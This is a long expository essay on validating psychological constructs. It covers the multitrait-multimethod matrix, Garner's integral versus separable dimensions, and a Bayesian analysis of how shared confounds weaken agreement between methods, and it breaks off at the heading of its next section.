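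The matrix remains useful when methods partly overlap. If two methods share something that raises all scores together, every correlation between them goes up, including those between different traits. In Campbell and Fiske's invented example, traits A and B correlate at about .42 across methods 2 and 3, compared with .22 across methods 1 and 2. The researcher can still check how far same-trait correlations exceed different-trait ones. Campbell and Fiske thought this relative validity was perhaps the most to hope for in practice.

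The comparison removes the overlap only if the overlap affects all the traits about equally. Suppose teachers and parents both mistake quiet children for anxious ones. Their ratings of anxiety will agree for the wrong reason, but their ratings of honesty may not be affected. The same-trait correlation for anxiety will then stand out from the neighbouring correlations just as it would if both groups could recognise anxiety. The matrix can expose this mistake only if the researcher includes quietness as one of the traits. Campbell and Fiske made the general point that a researcher can show that a measure differs from the other traits in the matrix, but never that it differs from all other traits.

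Another study tested knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, each with verbal and pictorial questions. Philip Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variance came from a general factor common to all four tests. This factor could have reflected real knowledge, perhaps from working in a factory. It could also have reflected test-taking skill or effort, since all four tests used multiple-choice questions and the same kind of answer sheet. Campbell and Fiske concluded that nobody could interpret the general factor without adding more varied methods and less closely related traits.

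### One researcher's method is another's trait

Whether something counts as a trait or as part of the method depends on what the researcher wants to know. The tendency to agree with statements is a nuisance to a researcher measuring anxiety, but a researcher studying conformity may want to measure that tendency, and would then have to worry about anxiety affecting the scores.

Campbell and Fiske demonstrated this by rearranging the data on social intelligence so that memory, comprehension and vocabulary were the traits, and social and abstract content were the two methods of measuring them. The correlation of .48 between sense of humour and prose comprehension, which had counted against the test of social intelligence, became evidence of convergent validity for comprehension. Vocabulary also showed some validity (.47), but memory did not (.31). Only the correlations between measures that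 differed in both trait and method kept the same role in both arrangements, which is why Campbell and Fiske considered comparisons with them the most generally useful.

### Predictions beyond the matrix

The matrix shows whether measures of a trait are good enough to use, but a construct usually belongs to a wider theory. Cronbach and Meehl had argued that a construct's meaning comes from what they called a nomological network, the set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Researchers validate a test by checking predictions made from this network.

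In their example, a test correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. It also correlates at .45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and at .55 with how badly people think while receiving painful electric shocks, which supports the anxiety interpretation. The test hardly correlates with social class or career goals, which counts against ambition. If a prediction fails, however, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, and the failure alone does not show which.

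Cronbach and Meehl allowed two operations to count as measures of the same construct even if their scores could not be correlated. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a laboratory, although no procedure measures both, because a well-supported theory connects the two procedures to the same quantity. The matrix requires less theory, but it requires scores for the same individuals on every measure.

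Campbell and Fiske thought researchers should check their measures before testing a theory. Suppose a theory predicts that trait A correlates with trait B but not with trait C, and a psychologist finds this pattern after measuring A and B with questionnaires and C by observing behaviour. Method variance could have produced the whole result, because only A and B share a method. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice either, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

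### Why statistical models ran into trouble

Trochim compares reading a matrix to a doctor reading an X-ray, and thinks this reliance on judgment put off researchers who wanted a single number. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, describe other early complaints. The criteria do not separate method variance from random error, and an unreliable measure correlates weakly with everything. Critics suggested correcting for unreliability, which is normally done by dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This would raise the .57 for self-esteem to .57/√(.89 × .93) ≈ .63. The criteria also work best if methods are unrelated to one another and affect all traits equally, which may not be true.

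One popular solution was to divide up the variance. Schmitt and Stults describe a study in which five raters judged people's work on four aspects of performance. Ratings of different aspects by different raters correlated at .29 on average, which suggests that 29% of the variance came from some people getting better ratings in general. Ratings of different aspects by the same rater correlated at .52, so another 23% came from the raters' halo effects. Ratings of the same aspect by different raters correlated at .42, which leaves 13% for the aspects the raters were supposed to distinguish. The remaining 35% was random error and effects specific to particular combinations of rater and aspect. These figures summarise the whole matrix, so they don't show which aspects the raters judged well.

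Later models tried to estimate the effects for each measure separately. They treat a score as a sum:

score = a × trait + m × method + error

If all three parts are independent and we scale the scores and factors to have a variance of 1, then a² is the share of the variance that comes from the trait, m² is the share from the method, and the rest is error. If we assume that the two methods in the children's matrix are unrelated and that a is the same for every measure, then the two measures of self-esteem have only the trait in common, so a² = .57. The method shares are the gaps calculated earlier, .29 for the questionnaire and .46 for the teachers' ratings. This leaves 1 − .57 − .29 = .14 for error in the questionnaire. For the teachers' ratings it leaves 1 − .57 − .46 = −.03, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative.

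Letting the trait have more weight in the questionnaire than in the ratings solves the problem here, but psychologists' models already allow the weights to differ, and they still often fail. The model closest to Campbell and Fiske's thinking lets traits correlate with traits and methods with methods. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that software fitting this model often finds no solution or returns negative variances, even for data simulated to fit it. Simpler versions, which assume that methods are unrelated or leave one method out, are more stable. However, they restrict what researchers can learn about the methods, and experts disagree on which version to use.

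Most of these models also assume that trait and method effects add together, so they cannot detect when a method works well for one trait and badly for another. This is often what a researcher most wants to know.

### Returning to the 1959 criteria

Marsh and colleagues propose keeping Campbell and Fiske's comparisons but improving the correlations used in them. Researchers would use several questions for each combination of trait and method, ideally at least three, and estimate how the underlying characteristics correlate once random error is removed. This requires only an ordinary measurement model, which rarely fails to produce a solution. They would then calculate a standard error for each difference between correlations, to test whether one correlation is significantly higher than another.

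They also give the two sides of the matrix equal status. Their example uses data from 18,047 eighth-grade students in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. It covers five characteristics, including achievement and self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject), in mathematics and four sciences, with the school subject taking the place of the method.

Self-concept in mathematics correlated at .51 with self-concept in physics, at .35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics (wanting to do well for the sake of some further reward), and at .20 with extrinsic motivation in physics. If self-concept is the trait, .51 is the evidence of convergence, and it is higher than both other correlations. If mathematics is the trait, the evidence of convergence is .35, which is higher than .20 but lower than .51. Passing the third criterion in one arrangement therefore always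 means failing it in the other, so researchers who use this criterion have to decide first which dimension of the matrix to treat as the trait.

Averaged over the whole matrix, correlations for the same characteristic in different subjects were .28 higher than those that shared neither characteristic nor subject. They were only .04 higher than correlations for different characteristics in the same subject. But the correlations varied widely between characteristics, with those across subjects ranging from .68 to .82 for achievement and from .13 to .51 for self-concept. A model that only adds separate effects could not represent this pattern properly.

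The example demonstrates the statistics more convincingly than it tests whether the measures are valid. Except for achievement, the study measured every characteristic through students' answers to similarly worded questions about each subject. A student who tends to agree with such questions could do so for both physics and mathematics, and removing random error does not remove that tendency. Marsh and colleagues allowed for similarities between particular questions, but separating students' attitudes from their way of answering would require another method, such as asking their teachers.

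## Integral and separable dimensions: a long trial of the principle

Wendell Garner, one of the three psychologists who named converging operations in 1956, later applied the principle to a construct in perception. He proposed that people perceive some pairs of dimensions, or ways in which stimuli can vary, as a single whole (integral) and other pairs as two separate things (separable). The standard example of an integral pair is the brightness and saturation (vividness) of a patch of colour. The size of a circle and the angle of a line inside it are separable, because people can judge the size without being distracted by the angle.

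Algom and Fitousi, in *Half a century of research on Garner interference and the separability-integrality distinction*, credit Garner with the accepted definition of integral and separable dimensions and with the converging operations that support it. These operations agreed well at first, but psychologists then found cases where they disagreed and began to doubt what the earlier agreement had shown.

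### Four ways to tell the pairs apart

The distinction began with judgments of similarity. Suppose two stimuli differ by x on one dimension and by y on the other. The city-block rule adds the differences, so the distance is d = x + y. The Euclidean rule takes the straight-line distance between them, so d = √(x² + y²). If x is 3 and y is 4, the distance is 7 by the city-block rule and 5 by the Euclidean rule. Researchers ask people to judge the similarity of many pairs of stimuli and check which rule fits the judgments better.

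Burns (2014), in *The Many Faces of Garner Interference*, traces the early results. In 1950 Fred Attneave found that the city-block rule fitted judgments of parallelograms that varied in size and tilt. Warren Torgerson reported in 1958 that the Euclidean rule fitted judgments of colours that varied in brightness and saturation. Rotating the axes changes city-block distances but not Euclidean (straight-line) distances. The Euclidean rule therefore gives no pair of axes a special status, whereas a good city-block fit suggests that people use those particular dimensions.

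Ray Hyman and Arnold Well noticed in 1967 that this reasoning was circular. Psychologists put a pair of dimensions in one class because the Euclidean rule fitted, and then explained the fit by the class. Garner and Gary Felfoldy looked for a way out in 1970, with two tests that measured how fast people sort stimuli. They used four sets of stimuli, each of which combined two levels of one dimension with two levels of another. For a person who has to sort colour patches by brightness, the tasks are:

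- Control: two patches differ only in brightness.
- Correlated: two patches differ in brightness and saturation together, so either dimension gives the answer.
- Filtering: all four patches appear, and the person has to ignore saturation.

People show Garner interference if they are slower in the filtering task than in the control task, and a redundancy gain if they are faster in the correlated task than in the control task. An integral pair should produce both effects because people can't keep the second dimension out of their judgment, but a separable pair should produce neither because people can attend to brightness alone.

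Brightness and saturation produced both effects, whichever dimension people judged. When Garner and Felfoldy put the two dimensions in separate patches, varying brightness in one and saturation in its neighbour, reaction times in the three tasks did not differ significantly. Hyman and Well had already found that separating the patches made similarity judgments follow the pattern for separable dimensions. Changing only the display therefore changed both speeded sorting and unhurried similarity judgments, which is good evidence that both depend on how people perceive the patches. Garner and Felfoldy argued that a concept needs support from several operations to mean more than any one result, because a concept tied to a single operation is "nothing more than a restatement of an experimental result".

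The fourth operation is free sorting. Smith and Kemler (1977) illustrate it in *Developmental Trends in Free Classification* with a small black shape, a small white shape and a slightly larger light grey one. A person who groups the two small shapes is sorting by a single dimension, while one who groups the white and light grey shapes is sorting by overall similarity. Stephen Handel and Shiro Imai had found in 1972 that adults mostly sorted stimuli that varied in brightness and saturation by similarity, and stimuli that varied in size and lightness by single dimensions.

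Smith and Kemler gave sets of three such shapes to ten children in each of three school grades. Excluding the few haphazard choices, children of about five sorted by a single dimension 40% and 34% of the time in the two kinds of set where the rules conflicted. Children of about eleven did so 66% and 68% of the time. Size and brightness may therefore be integral for young children and separable for older ones. Bryan Shepp and Karyl Swartz had found a similar change in speeded sorting of colour and shape. First-graders showed both interference and a redundancy gain, and fourth-graders showed neither.

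Smith and Kemler also tried free sorting with colour and shape, and even the youngest children matched on a single dimension 96% of the time when only one such match was available. This is weak evidence against Shepp and Swartz, because the sorting task could hardly have come out differently. A red square and a blue circle don't differ slightly, as white and light grey do, so the only obvious measure of overall similarity is the number of features that two stimuli share. Sorting by similarity and sorting by dimension therefore produce the same groups.

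### Pitch and loudness

Grau and Kemler Nelson (1988) made the most thorough use of Garner's operations on a single pair of dimensions in *The Distinction Between Integral And Separable Dimensions*, which reports six experiments on the pitch and loudness of tones. In the first, they scaled the tones so that perceived pitch would stay constant when loudness varied, and vice versa. Otherwise, a louder tone might also have sounded higher, and people who seemed distracted by loudness might have heard a change in pitch.

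The next three experiments applied Garner's operations:

- In speeded sorting, people were faster when pitch and loudness varied together and slower when they had to ignore one of them.
- In unhurried sorting, people grouped the tones mainly by overall similarity.
- In judgments of similarity, the Euclidean rule fitted better than the city-block rule.

These results support one another because the tasks make different demands. Time pressure might explain why people fail to ignore loudness in speeded sorting, but not how they group tones when they have as long as they like. A habit of grouping things by general resemblance might explain that grouping, but not the slower reactions in the speeded task. However, the Euclidean rule's fit was good only relative to that of the city-block rule. *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions* (Blunden, Wang and colleagues, 2015) notes,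 citing Grau and Kemler Nelson, that the best rule for many supposedly integral pairs lies between the two.

### Splitting the construct or blaming the test

Other stimuli gave mixed results. James Pomerantz and Garner used pairs of parentheses in 1973, each of which could face left or right. People could not ignore one parenthesis while judging the other, but they gained nothing when the two varied together. Charles Wood reported in 1974 that people could attend to the pitch of a spoken syllable and ignore its consonant, but could not attend to the consonant and ignore the pitch. By 1976 Garner had divided pairs of dimensions into four types:

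| Type | Interference | Redundancy gain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral | Yes | Yes | Brightness and saturation in one patch |
| Separable | No | No | Brightness and saturation in separate patches |
| Configural | Yes | No | Directions of two parentheses |
| Asymmetric | For one dimension only | Yes | Pitch and consonant of a syllable |

When two operations disagree, researchers can split the construct, as Garner did, or conclude that one of the operations is a poor test of it. They can always split a construct by naming each combination of results, so a split needs support beyond the disagreement that prompted it.

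The configural type has some support of this kind. The pair "()" looks like a closed shape, and the other three pairs do not. In all three tasks, people were reliably faster at telling "()" from another pair than at telling two of the other pairs apart, whether one parenthesis differed or both. This makes sense if they were noticing closure instead of the direction of each parenthesis. Closure also explains why a second difference didn't help them.

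The asymmetric type looks weaker. In 1993 Robert Melara and Jeffrey Mounts studied interference between a word and the colour in which it appears. They showed that they could create or reverse an asymmetry by changing how easy the colours or the words were to tell apart, because the easier dimension interfered with the harder one. An experimenter who used only one set of colours could have mistaken the resulting asymmetry for a general fact about colours and words.

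Algom, Dekel and Pansky (1996) found something similar with numerals that varied in numerical value and printed size. When the values were about as easy to tell apart as the sizes, people could ignore either dimension as long as the two varied independently. When the two were correlated, people showed a redundancy gain, but also Stroop interference, responding more slowly when value and size conflicted, as with a small number in large print. When one dimension was easier to discriminate, interference became asymmetric. Algom and colleagues concluded that number and size have a unique relation that none of Garner's four types describes.

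A split seems justified when the new type explains results that researchers did not use to define it, as closure does. If the disagreement disappears or reverses when they change an incidental feature of the stimuli, the test is more likely to be flawed. Researchers should therefore make a pair's two dimensions equally easy to judge before classifying the pair as asymmetric.

### Similarity as a shared confound

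Agreement between the tests can mislead too. Suppose two patches in the control task are one unit apart in brightness. In the correlated task, the patches are also one unit apart in saturation, so by the Euclidean rule they are √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 units apart. People generally sort stimuli faster when they look less alike, so a redundancy gain could result from the greater distance alone.

Lockhead and King (1977), in *Classifying integral stimuli*, tested this explanation in two experiments. The distance between stimuli, not redundancy, predicted performance in the control and correlated tasks. They thought distance could also explain the results of filtering tasks, and concluded that some common operational definitions of integrality are usually confounded with similarity. They still believed that people process integral stimuli as wholes, and counted their results as evidence for it. But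 if similarity determines both performance in speeded sorting and how people group stimuli by resemblance, the tests are less independent than they appear.

Lockhead and King also warned that the dimensions an experimenter varies may affect each other's appearance. As an invented example, suppose that raising a patch's brightness by one unit also makes it look half a unit more saturated, and that raising its saturation by one unit makes it look half a unit brighter. The four patches then have perceived (brightness, saturation) values of (0, 0), (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 1.5). The control pairs are √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 units apart, while one correlated pair is 2.12 units apart and the other only 0.71.

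People should therefore respond faster with one correlated pair than in the control task, and slower with the other. They should also be slow in the filtering task, because it includes the two patches that are 0.71 units apart, which need opposite answers. Interference and a redundancy gain can both result from how the colours look, without the assumption that people perceive the colours as unanalysed wholes. In 1994, F. Gregory Ashby and W. Todd Maddox called this kind of distortion mean-shift integrality.

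Burns's own experiment produced a pattern of this kind. He tested nine people on colours and nine on computer-generated faces that varied in weight, age and gender. The colours varied in saturation and brightness, the pair that psychologists most often use as an example of integrality. Eight of the nine people tested on colours showed significant interference when they judged saturation and had to ignore brightness, and all nine did when they judged brightness and had to ignore saturation. In the correlated task, the group was faster with one pairing of saturation and brightness but slower with the other.

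Across the colours and faces, the group results showed interference in nine of twelve cases. Only five of the twelve correlated pairings produced a redundancy gain, and two produced a loss. The two tests gave conflicting results for the age and gender of faces. The group gained from one of the two ways of correlating age with gender, but showed no significant interference when it had to ignore either one. The gains were also small. For colours, times averaged 686 milliseconds in the control task, 672 in the correlated task and 741 in the filtering task.

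A redundancy gain may not require the dimensions to interact. Imagine a person processes brightness and saturation separately, and each takes 500 or 700 milliseconds with equal probability. Either one alone takes 600 milliseconds on average. In the correlated task, the person can answer as soon as the faster one finishes. Both are slow only a quarter of the time, so the average falls to 550 milliseconds.

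Interference also has rival explanations. The filtering task has four stimuli and the control task only two, so people have more to remember and confuse. In the control task, they can also repeat their last answer if the stimulus is the same and switch if it has changed. This shortcut fails in the filtering task, because a patch can change in saturation and still need the same answer. *Dimensional Interaction is Driven by Feature Integration* reports three experiments that support a related account, in which interference comes from the way people bind features together from one trial to the next.

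Burns used the third dimension to separate these explanations. He could let a second irrelevant dimension vary while keeping the number of stimuli at four, or increase the number of stimuli to eight. The number of stimuli made little difference, but varying the second irrelevant dimension often made people faster. Those who judged brightness averaged 668 milliseconds with one irrelevant dimension and 626 with two irrelevant dimensions and eight stimuli. None of the models Burns reviewed predicts that one irrelevant dimension slows people down and a second speeds them up again.

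Less switching between dimensions could account for some of the extra speed. In the sessions with two irrelevant dimensions, each person judged the same dimension throughout, while in the other sessions they switched between three.

### Whether people perceive the experimenter's dimensions

Patricia Cheng and Robert Pachella raised a different objection in 1984. People may fail a test of selective attention because the experimenter has chosen dimensions they don't perceive. If an experimenter varies the width and height of rectangles, but participants perceive area and shape, they will struggle to ignore height because changing it alters both area and shape. That interference would be a poor reason to conclude that people perceive rectangles as unanalysed wholes.

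As Blunden and colleagues explain, Cheng and Pachella wanted researchers to show that the dimensions they study match the ones people perceive, and that these dimensions still pass the tests for integrality. Cheng and Pachella also thought that the cases of interference without a redundancy gain, which Garner had classified as a new type, weakened integrality's power to explain anything.

Grau and Kemler Nelson's last two experiments addressed the problem of mismatched dimensions. If people don't perceive tones in terms of pitch and loudness, some other pair of axes should produce less interference. The researchers tried six alternative orientations of the axes and found that when rotation had any effect, it tended to increase interference. They then described the tones by volume and brightness, two other qualities of tones, and again found more interference than with pitch and loudness.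 People therefore do seem to perceive pitch and loudness as dimensions, even though they have trouble separating them.

This is a good answer to Cheng and Pachella for pitch and loudness, but it also counts against Garner's account. He wrote in 1974 that people do not perceive integral dimensions as dimensions. If so, no orientation of the axes should be easier than another. Melara, Lawrence Marks and Bonnie Potts later found an advantage for the usual axes with hue, saturation and brightness too, and argued that people have immediate access to each dimension. Kemler Nelson (1993), in *Processing Integral Dimensions*, replied that the three had misread the evidence for special axes, and that their own data supported holistic processing. Both sides accepted that these dimensions interfere with each other, but they disagreed about what integrality is.

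Some researchers have since defined integrality by how people process the dimensions. In a pooled process, information about both dimensions adds to a single running total, and the person answers when the total is high enough. In a separate process, each dimension has its own total. The two processes predict different distributions of reaction times. Daniel Little and others found in 2013 that people pool brightness and saturation but process brightness and size separately.

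Blunden and colleagues applied this test to blended faces, which earlier experiments had suggested were integral. Some of the 16 people tested pooled the two dimensions, and others processed them separately. Averaging across all 16 would have hidden this difference, and calling the faces simply integral or separable would be misleading.

### What the operations converge on

Grace's 2001 defence of operationism drew on the 1956 paper. He thought Stevens was wrong to treat a construct as valid when a single set of operations defined it, and that using several independent sets would solve the problem. Bickhard, in *The Tragedy of Operationalism*, quotes Grace's view that converging operations are "the only means of making potentially valid inferences about unobservable constructs or processes".

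Green's reply was that operations which define a concept have only each other to converge on. It rests on an objection that the philosopher L. J. Russell made in 1928. If a ruler and triangulation define different concepts of length, then so do two different rulers, or the same ruler on two occasions. The same reasoning would make interference in Garner's laboratory a different concept from interference in Burns's. Green had also argued in 1992 that without an underlying property, nobody should be troubled when two operations disagree. Garner and his critics clearly were troubled, since they spent decades trying to explain why some stimuli pass one test and fail another. That work would have been pointless if each test defined its own kind of integrality.

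Bickhard objected that Grace had confused testing a claim with defining a concept. If a theory says that one task needs an extra mental step, longer reaction times are evidence for that step but do not define it. He also denied that converging operations are the only route to a valid inference. For example, one explanation of interference was that filtering makes perception more variable. In Ashby and Maddox's version, this should make the slowest responses slower and the fastest ones faster. In 1997, Robert Nosofsky and Thomas Palmeri found that the fastest responses were slower as well. Average response times had left the explanation open, but the same task could exclude it once they looked beyond the average. Grace could answer that a new analysis is a new operation, but then almost any good test would count as a converging operation.

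Feest had already questioned in 2005 how much this debate had to do with psychologists' practice. She starts from researchers who want to study something they don't yet understand. In an interview with Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, she gave the example of implicit memory, which influences people without their awareness. Psychologists first identified it through priming tests, which detect how an earlier experience affects a later response. People could do poorly on ordinary memory tests and still do well on these. The priming test gave researchers a preliminary definition, but they did not have to believe that implicit memory was nothing more than a test score. They could use the definition to learn more, devise other measures and then revise it.

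The history of integrality fits Feest's account best. Psychologists began with a distance rule, added tests of speed and free sorting, introduced new types when the tests disagreed, and later proposed a definition based on pooled processing. They treated these changes as corrections to their beliefs about the same subject. If the original tests had defined integrality, each change would have created a new subject. Green is right that such corrections require a construct separate from the tests. Grace is right that one test was not enough, but most of the progress came from cases where the tests disagreed, and his account offers little help with those.

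Feest's account also allows that the original construct may turn out to be several different things, which may well be true here. Dimensions could produce some of Garner's results if they change each other's appearance, if people can't ignore them, or if people pool them into one decision. There is strong evidence that people have difficulty keeping brightness apart from saturation, and pitch apart from loudness. The evidence that they perceive unanalysed wholes is much weaker, because Garner's tests can give the same results even when people have access to each dimension.

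## How much agreement is worth when methods share a confound

Lockhead and King's objection to Garner's tests applies to any set of operations. If one factor other than the construct can produce positive results on all of them, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. We can calculate how much weaker, and the answer depends mainly on how likely that factor is.

### When likelihood ratios multiply

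Suppose a researcher uses two operations to test whether a language model represents truth. Let H be the hypothesis that it does, and let E₁ and E₂ be positive results from the first and second operations. P(H) is the probability of H before either result, and P(E₁ | H) is the probability that the first operation is positive if H is true. The odds on H are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of .75 gives odds of 3.

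By Bayes' theorem, the odds after both results (the posterior odds) equal the odds beforehand (the prior odds) times a likelihood ratio:

P(H | E₁ and E₂) / P(not-H | E₁ and E₂) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E₁ and E₂ | H) / P(E₁ and E₂ | not-H)]

The last factor compares how probable the two positive results are if the construct is real with how probable they are if it isn't. Each operation also has a likelihood ratio of its own, such as P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not-H), and it is tempting to multiply the separate ratios. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, set out two conditions that together justify this:

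- P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)
- P(E₁ and E₂ | not-H) = P(E₁ | not-H) × P(E₂ | not-H)

Once we know whether the construct is real, one result must give us no further information about the other. Before we know, the results can be strongly related, just as two good thermometers agree because both respond to the temperature.

Results from methods that use different materials or theories can each support a claim and still count against it together. In one of Stegenga and Menon's invented cases, a detective finds a blond hair and some type A blood, both of which must be the murderer's. Half the suspects come from La Jolla. Of these, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, while both figures are 40% for the other suspects. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from .5 to .6. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with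 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to a third. This happens even though the hair and blood tests have nothing important in common, because the two features occur together less often among the La Jolla suspects.

### Two operations with one confound

A shared confound violates the second condition. Suppose each operation gives a positive result with probability .9 if the construct is real and .3 if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 3. From even odds, one positive result raises the probability of the construct to .75. If the operations are independent, two positive results give a likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 = 9 and raise the probability to .90.

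Now suppose that when the construct is absent, a confound is present a quarter of the time and always makes both operations positive. The confound might be a set of test statements in which the true statements are also the more likely ones. To keep the comparison fair, we hold each operation's overall false-positive rate at .3. When the confound is absent too, each operation must then be positive with a probability of about .067, because .25 + .75 × .067 ≈ .30.

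1. If the construct is real, both operations are positive with probability .9 × .9 = .81.
2. If it is absent, both are positive with probability .25 + .75 × .067² ≈ .253.
3. The joint likelihood ratio is .81 / .253 ≈ 3.2, and the probability of the construct is 3.2 / 4.2 ≈ .76.

The second operation has raised the probability only from .75 to .76, although it is exactly as accurate as the first. A third operation can do much better if the confound doesn't affect it. If it is positive with probability .9 when the construct is real and .3 when it is not, with or without the confound, it multiplies the ratio by 3:

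| Positive results | Joint likelihood ratio | Probability of the construct |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 3 | .75 |
| Two independent operations | 9 | .90 |
| Two operations that share the confound | 3.2 | .76 |
| Three operations that share the confound | 2.9 | .74 |
| Two that share the confound and one that it doesn't affect | 9.6 | .91 |

A positive result from a third operation with the same confound makes the construct slightly less likely to be real. In this example the confound always produces a positive result, while a real construct does so only nine times in ten, so each positive result favors the confound. After fourteen positive results in a row, the construct would be less likely than not to be real.

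Researchers seldom know how probable a confound is, but rough figures can still help. If the confound were present only 1% of the time when the construct is absent, two positive results would give a probability of about .895 that the construct is present, almost as high as if the methods were fully independent. A critic who points out a possible confound therefore does little to weaken the conclusion without some reason to think the confound is likely.

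### How different methods can fail together

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt gave the general argument for using several methods. He called a result robust if it stays the same across independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring it. To analyse robustness, researchers compare these methods, find what stays the same and under what conditions, and explain any failures.

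Wimsatt compared two ways to organise an argument. A chain of m steps, each with an independent probability p₀ of error, is sound with probability (1 − p₀)ᵐ. For five steps with a 10% error rate, that is only .59. If there are instead m independent routes to the same conclusion, each with error probability p₀, they all fail with probability p₀ᵐ, which is .00001 for five routes. Wimsatt therefore thought that fallible people should prefer many short arguments to one long one.

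The second formula holds only if the operations are independent. With a false-positive rate of .3, three independent operations would all be wrong with probability .027 when the construct is absent. With the shared confound, that probability stays at or above .25, however many operations the researcher adds.

Wimsatt warned that this kind of illusory robustness is hard to detect, and gave an example from biology. Group selection is the idea that evolution can favour a trait because groups that have it do better than other groups. By the late 1970s biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of the process, and almost all of them predicted that it would rarely matter. But when Michael Wade tested group selection on flour beetles, he found that it could overwhelm selection between individuals. Wade then found five unrealistic assumptions common in the models, each of which counted strongly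 against group selection. Every model used at least three of them, and five models used all five. Some of the biologists who built the models were sympathetic to group selection but made these assumptions anyway. Wimsatt compared the mistake to the method bias that Campbell and Fiske had described.

Laboratory methods can share a single step in the same way. In 1960 the biologist Fitz-James reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome, which he had seen with both electron and light microscopes. Most scientists now think that preparing the samples created it. Stegenga and Menon attribute the agreement to a preparation technique shared by his different kinds of evidence.

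Their other example is from 1944, when Oswald Avery and his colleagues gave six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could turn one type of bacteria into another. Among other things, they analysed the substance's chemical composition, tested which enzymes destroyed it, and measured its molecular weight. Critics replied that all six tests used the same purified material, which could have contained up to 5% undetected protein, and that this protein might have caused the change. Avery's group was right about DNA, but the critics were also right that six results from one doubtful sample are worth much less than six independent results.

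### When repeating a test is better than varying it

Many philosophers have held that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than evidence of one kind. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions. In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability r. A reliable instrument gives a positive report exactly when the effect it tests for is present. An unreliable one gives a positive report with probability a, whether or not the effect is present.

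Suppose the hypothesis starts at even odds, and the effect occurs with probability .9 if the hypothesis is true and .1 if it is false. Each instrument has probability r = .2 of being reliable, meaning that it gives a positive report exactly when the effect occurs. An unreliable instrument gives a positive report with probability a = .2 each time, whether or not the effect occurs. Two positive reports from the same instrument then raise the probability of the hypothesis to .80, while two from separate instruments raise it to .77.

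Repeating the test with one instrument does better here because the repeat is also evidence about the instrument. An unreliable instrument would give a positive result only a fifth of the time, so two positives in a row suggest that it works. The probability that the instrument is reliable rises from .20 to .38 after the first positive report and to .76 after the second. With two instruments that each give one positive report, the probability for each reaches only .46. Separate instruments are better when (1 − a)(1 − r) is less than ½, and here it is .64.

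Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive report from the same instrument, on a different prediction, can lower confidence in the hypothesis. This can happen when the instrument is probably unreliable, unreliable instruments usually give positive reports, and the predicted effects would be rare even if the hypothesis were true. The second report is then mainly evidence that the instrument gives positive reports whatever it tests.

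The case for repetition depends on an unreliable instrument making its errors at random. Suppose instead that an unreliable instrument always gives the same result, positive with probability .2 and negative otherwise. A second report from the same instrument then leaves the probability of the hypothesis at .65, its value after the first report. A report from a second instrument still raises it to .77. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, found more generally that variety regains its advantage if unreliable sources are systematically biased.

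A probe is more like the stuck instrument, because rerunning it on the same activations gives the same answers. But Claveau found that even with biased sources, a partial increase in independence doesn't always strengthen the evidence. Claveau and Olivier Grenier reported more exceptions in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* and concluded that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Landes (2020) replied in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent.

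### Testing the rival directly

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that independence is the wrong way to define useful variety. His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He saw the same motion in pollen from other plants and then in inorganic materials, including a fragment of the Sphinx. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited such experiments as evidence that the motion comes from invisible movements within the fluid.

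The experiments on different kinds of pollen do not meet the second condition for multiplying likelihood ratios. If Perrin was wrong and some vital force in pollen moved the grains, then seeing one kind move would make it much more likely that another would too. But the second kind was still useful because it ruled out the unusual shape of the first kind as the cause, and the stone then ruled out a vital force.

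Schupbach proposes that a new method adds the right kind of variety if it can separate the favoured hypothesis from a rival that earlier results haven't ruled out. A positive result should be almost certain if the favoured hypothesis is true, and a negative one if the rival is. This is close to the elimination that Garner, Hake and Eriksen asked for in 1956, but Schupbach also works out how much each elimination adds to the support for the favoured hypothesis. If the two hypotheses can't both be true, the added support depends on how plausible the rival was to begin with and how well it fitted the earlier results.

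We can apply this to the worked example by multiplying the prior probability of each explanation by the probability that it would make both operations positive:

- Construct: .5 × .81 = .405
- Confound: .5 × .25 × 1 = .125
- Neither: .5 × .75 × .067² ≈ .002

Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the confound. If a third operation completely ruled out the confound without counting against the construct, the probability of the construct would rise from .76 to more than .99.

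A less perfect operation is almost as good. Suppose it is positive with probability .9 if the construct is real, .05 if the confound is present, and about .38 if neither is. Its overall false-positive rate is still .3, so a positive result alone would raise the probability to .75, as with the others. But after the first two results, it raises the probability to .98, compared with .91 for the operation that the confound doesn't affect. It does better because it is not independent of the first two, and is usually negative when the confound makes them wrongly positive.

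Schupbach is therefore right that independence isn't always the best aim, but his criterion requires researchers to know which rival explanation they want to eliminate. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, accept his account of the pollen experiments but describe a second strategy of using methods that differ in as many relevant ways as possible. This offers some protection against errors nobody has thought of. If researchers instead change one thing at a time and the result disappears, they know which change was responsible.

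### When methods disagree

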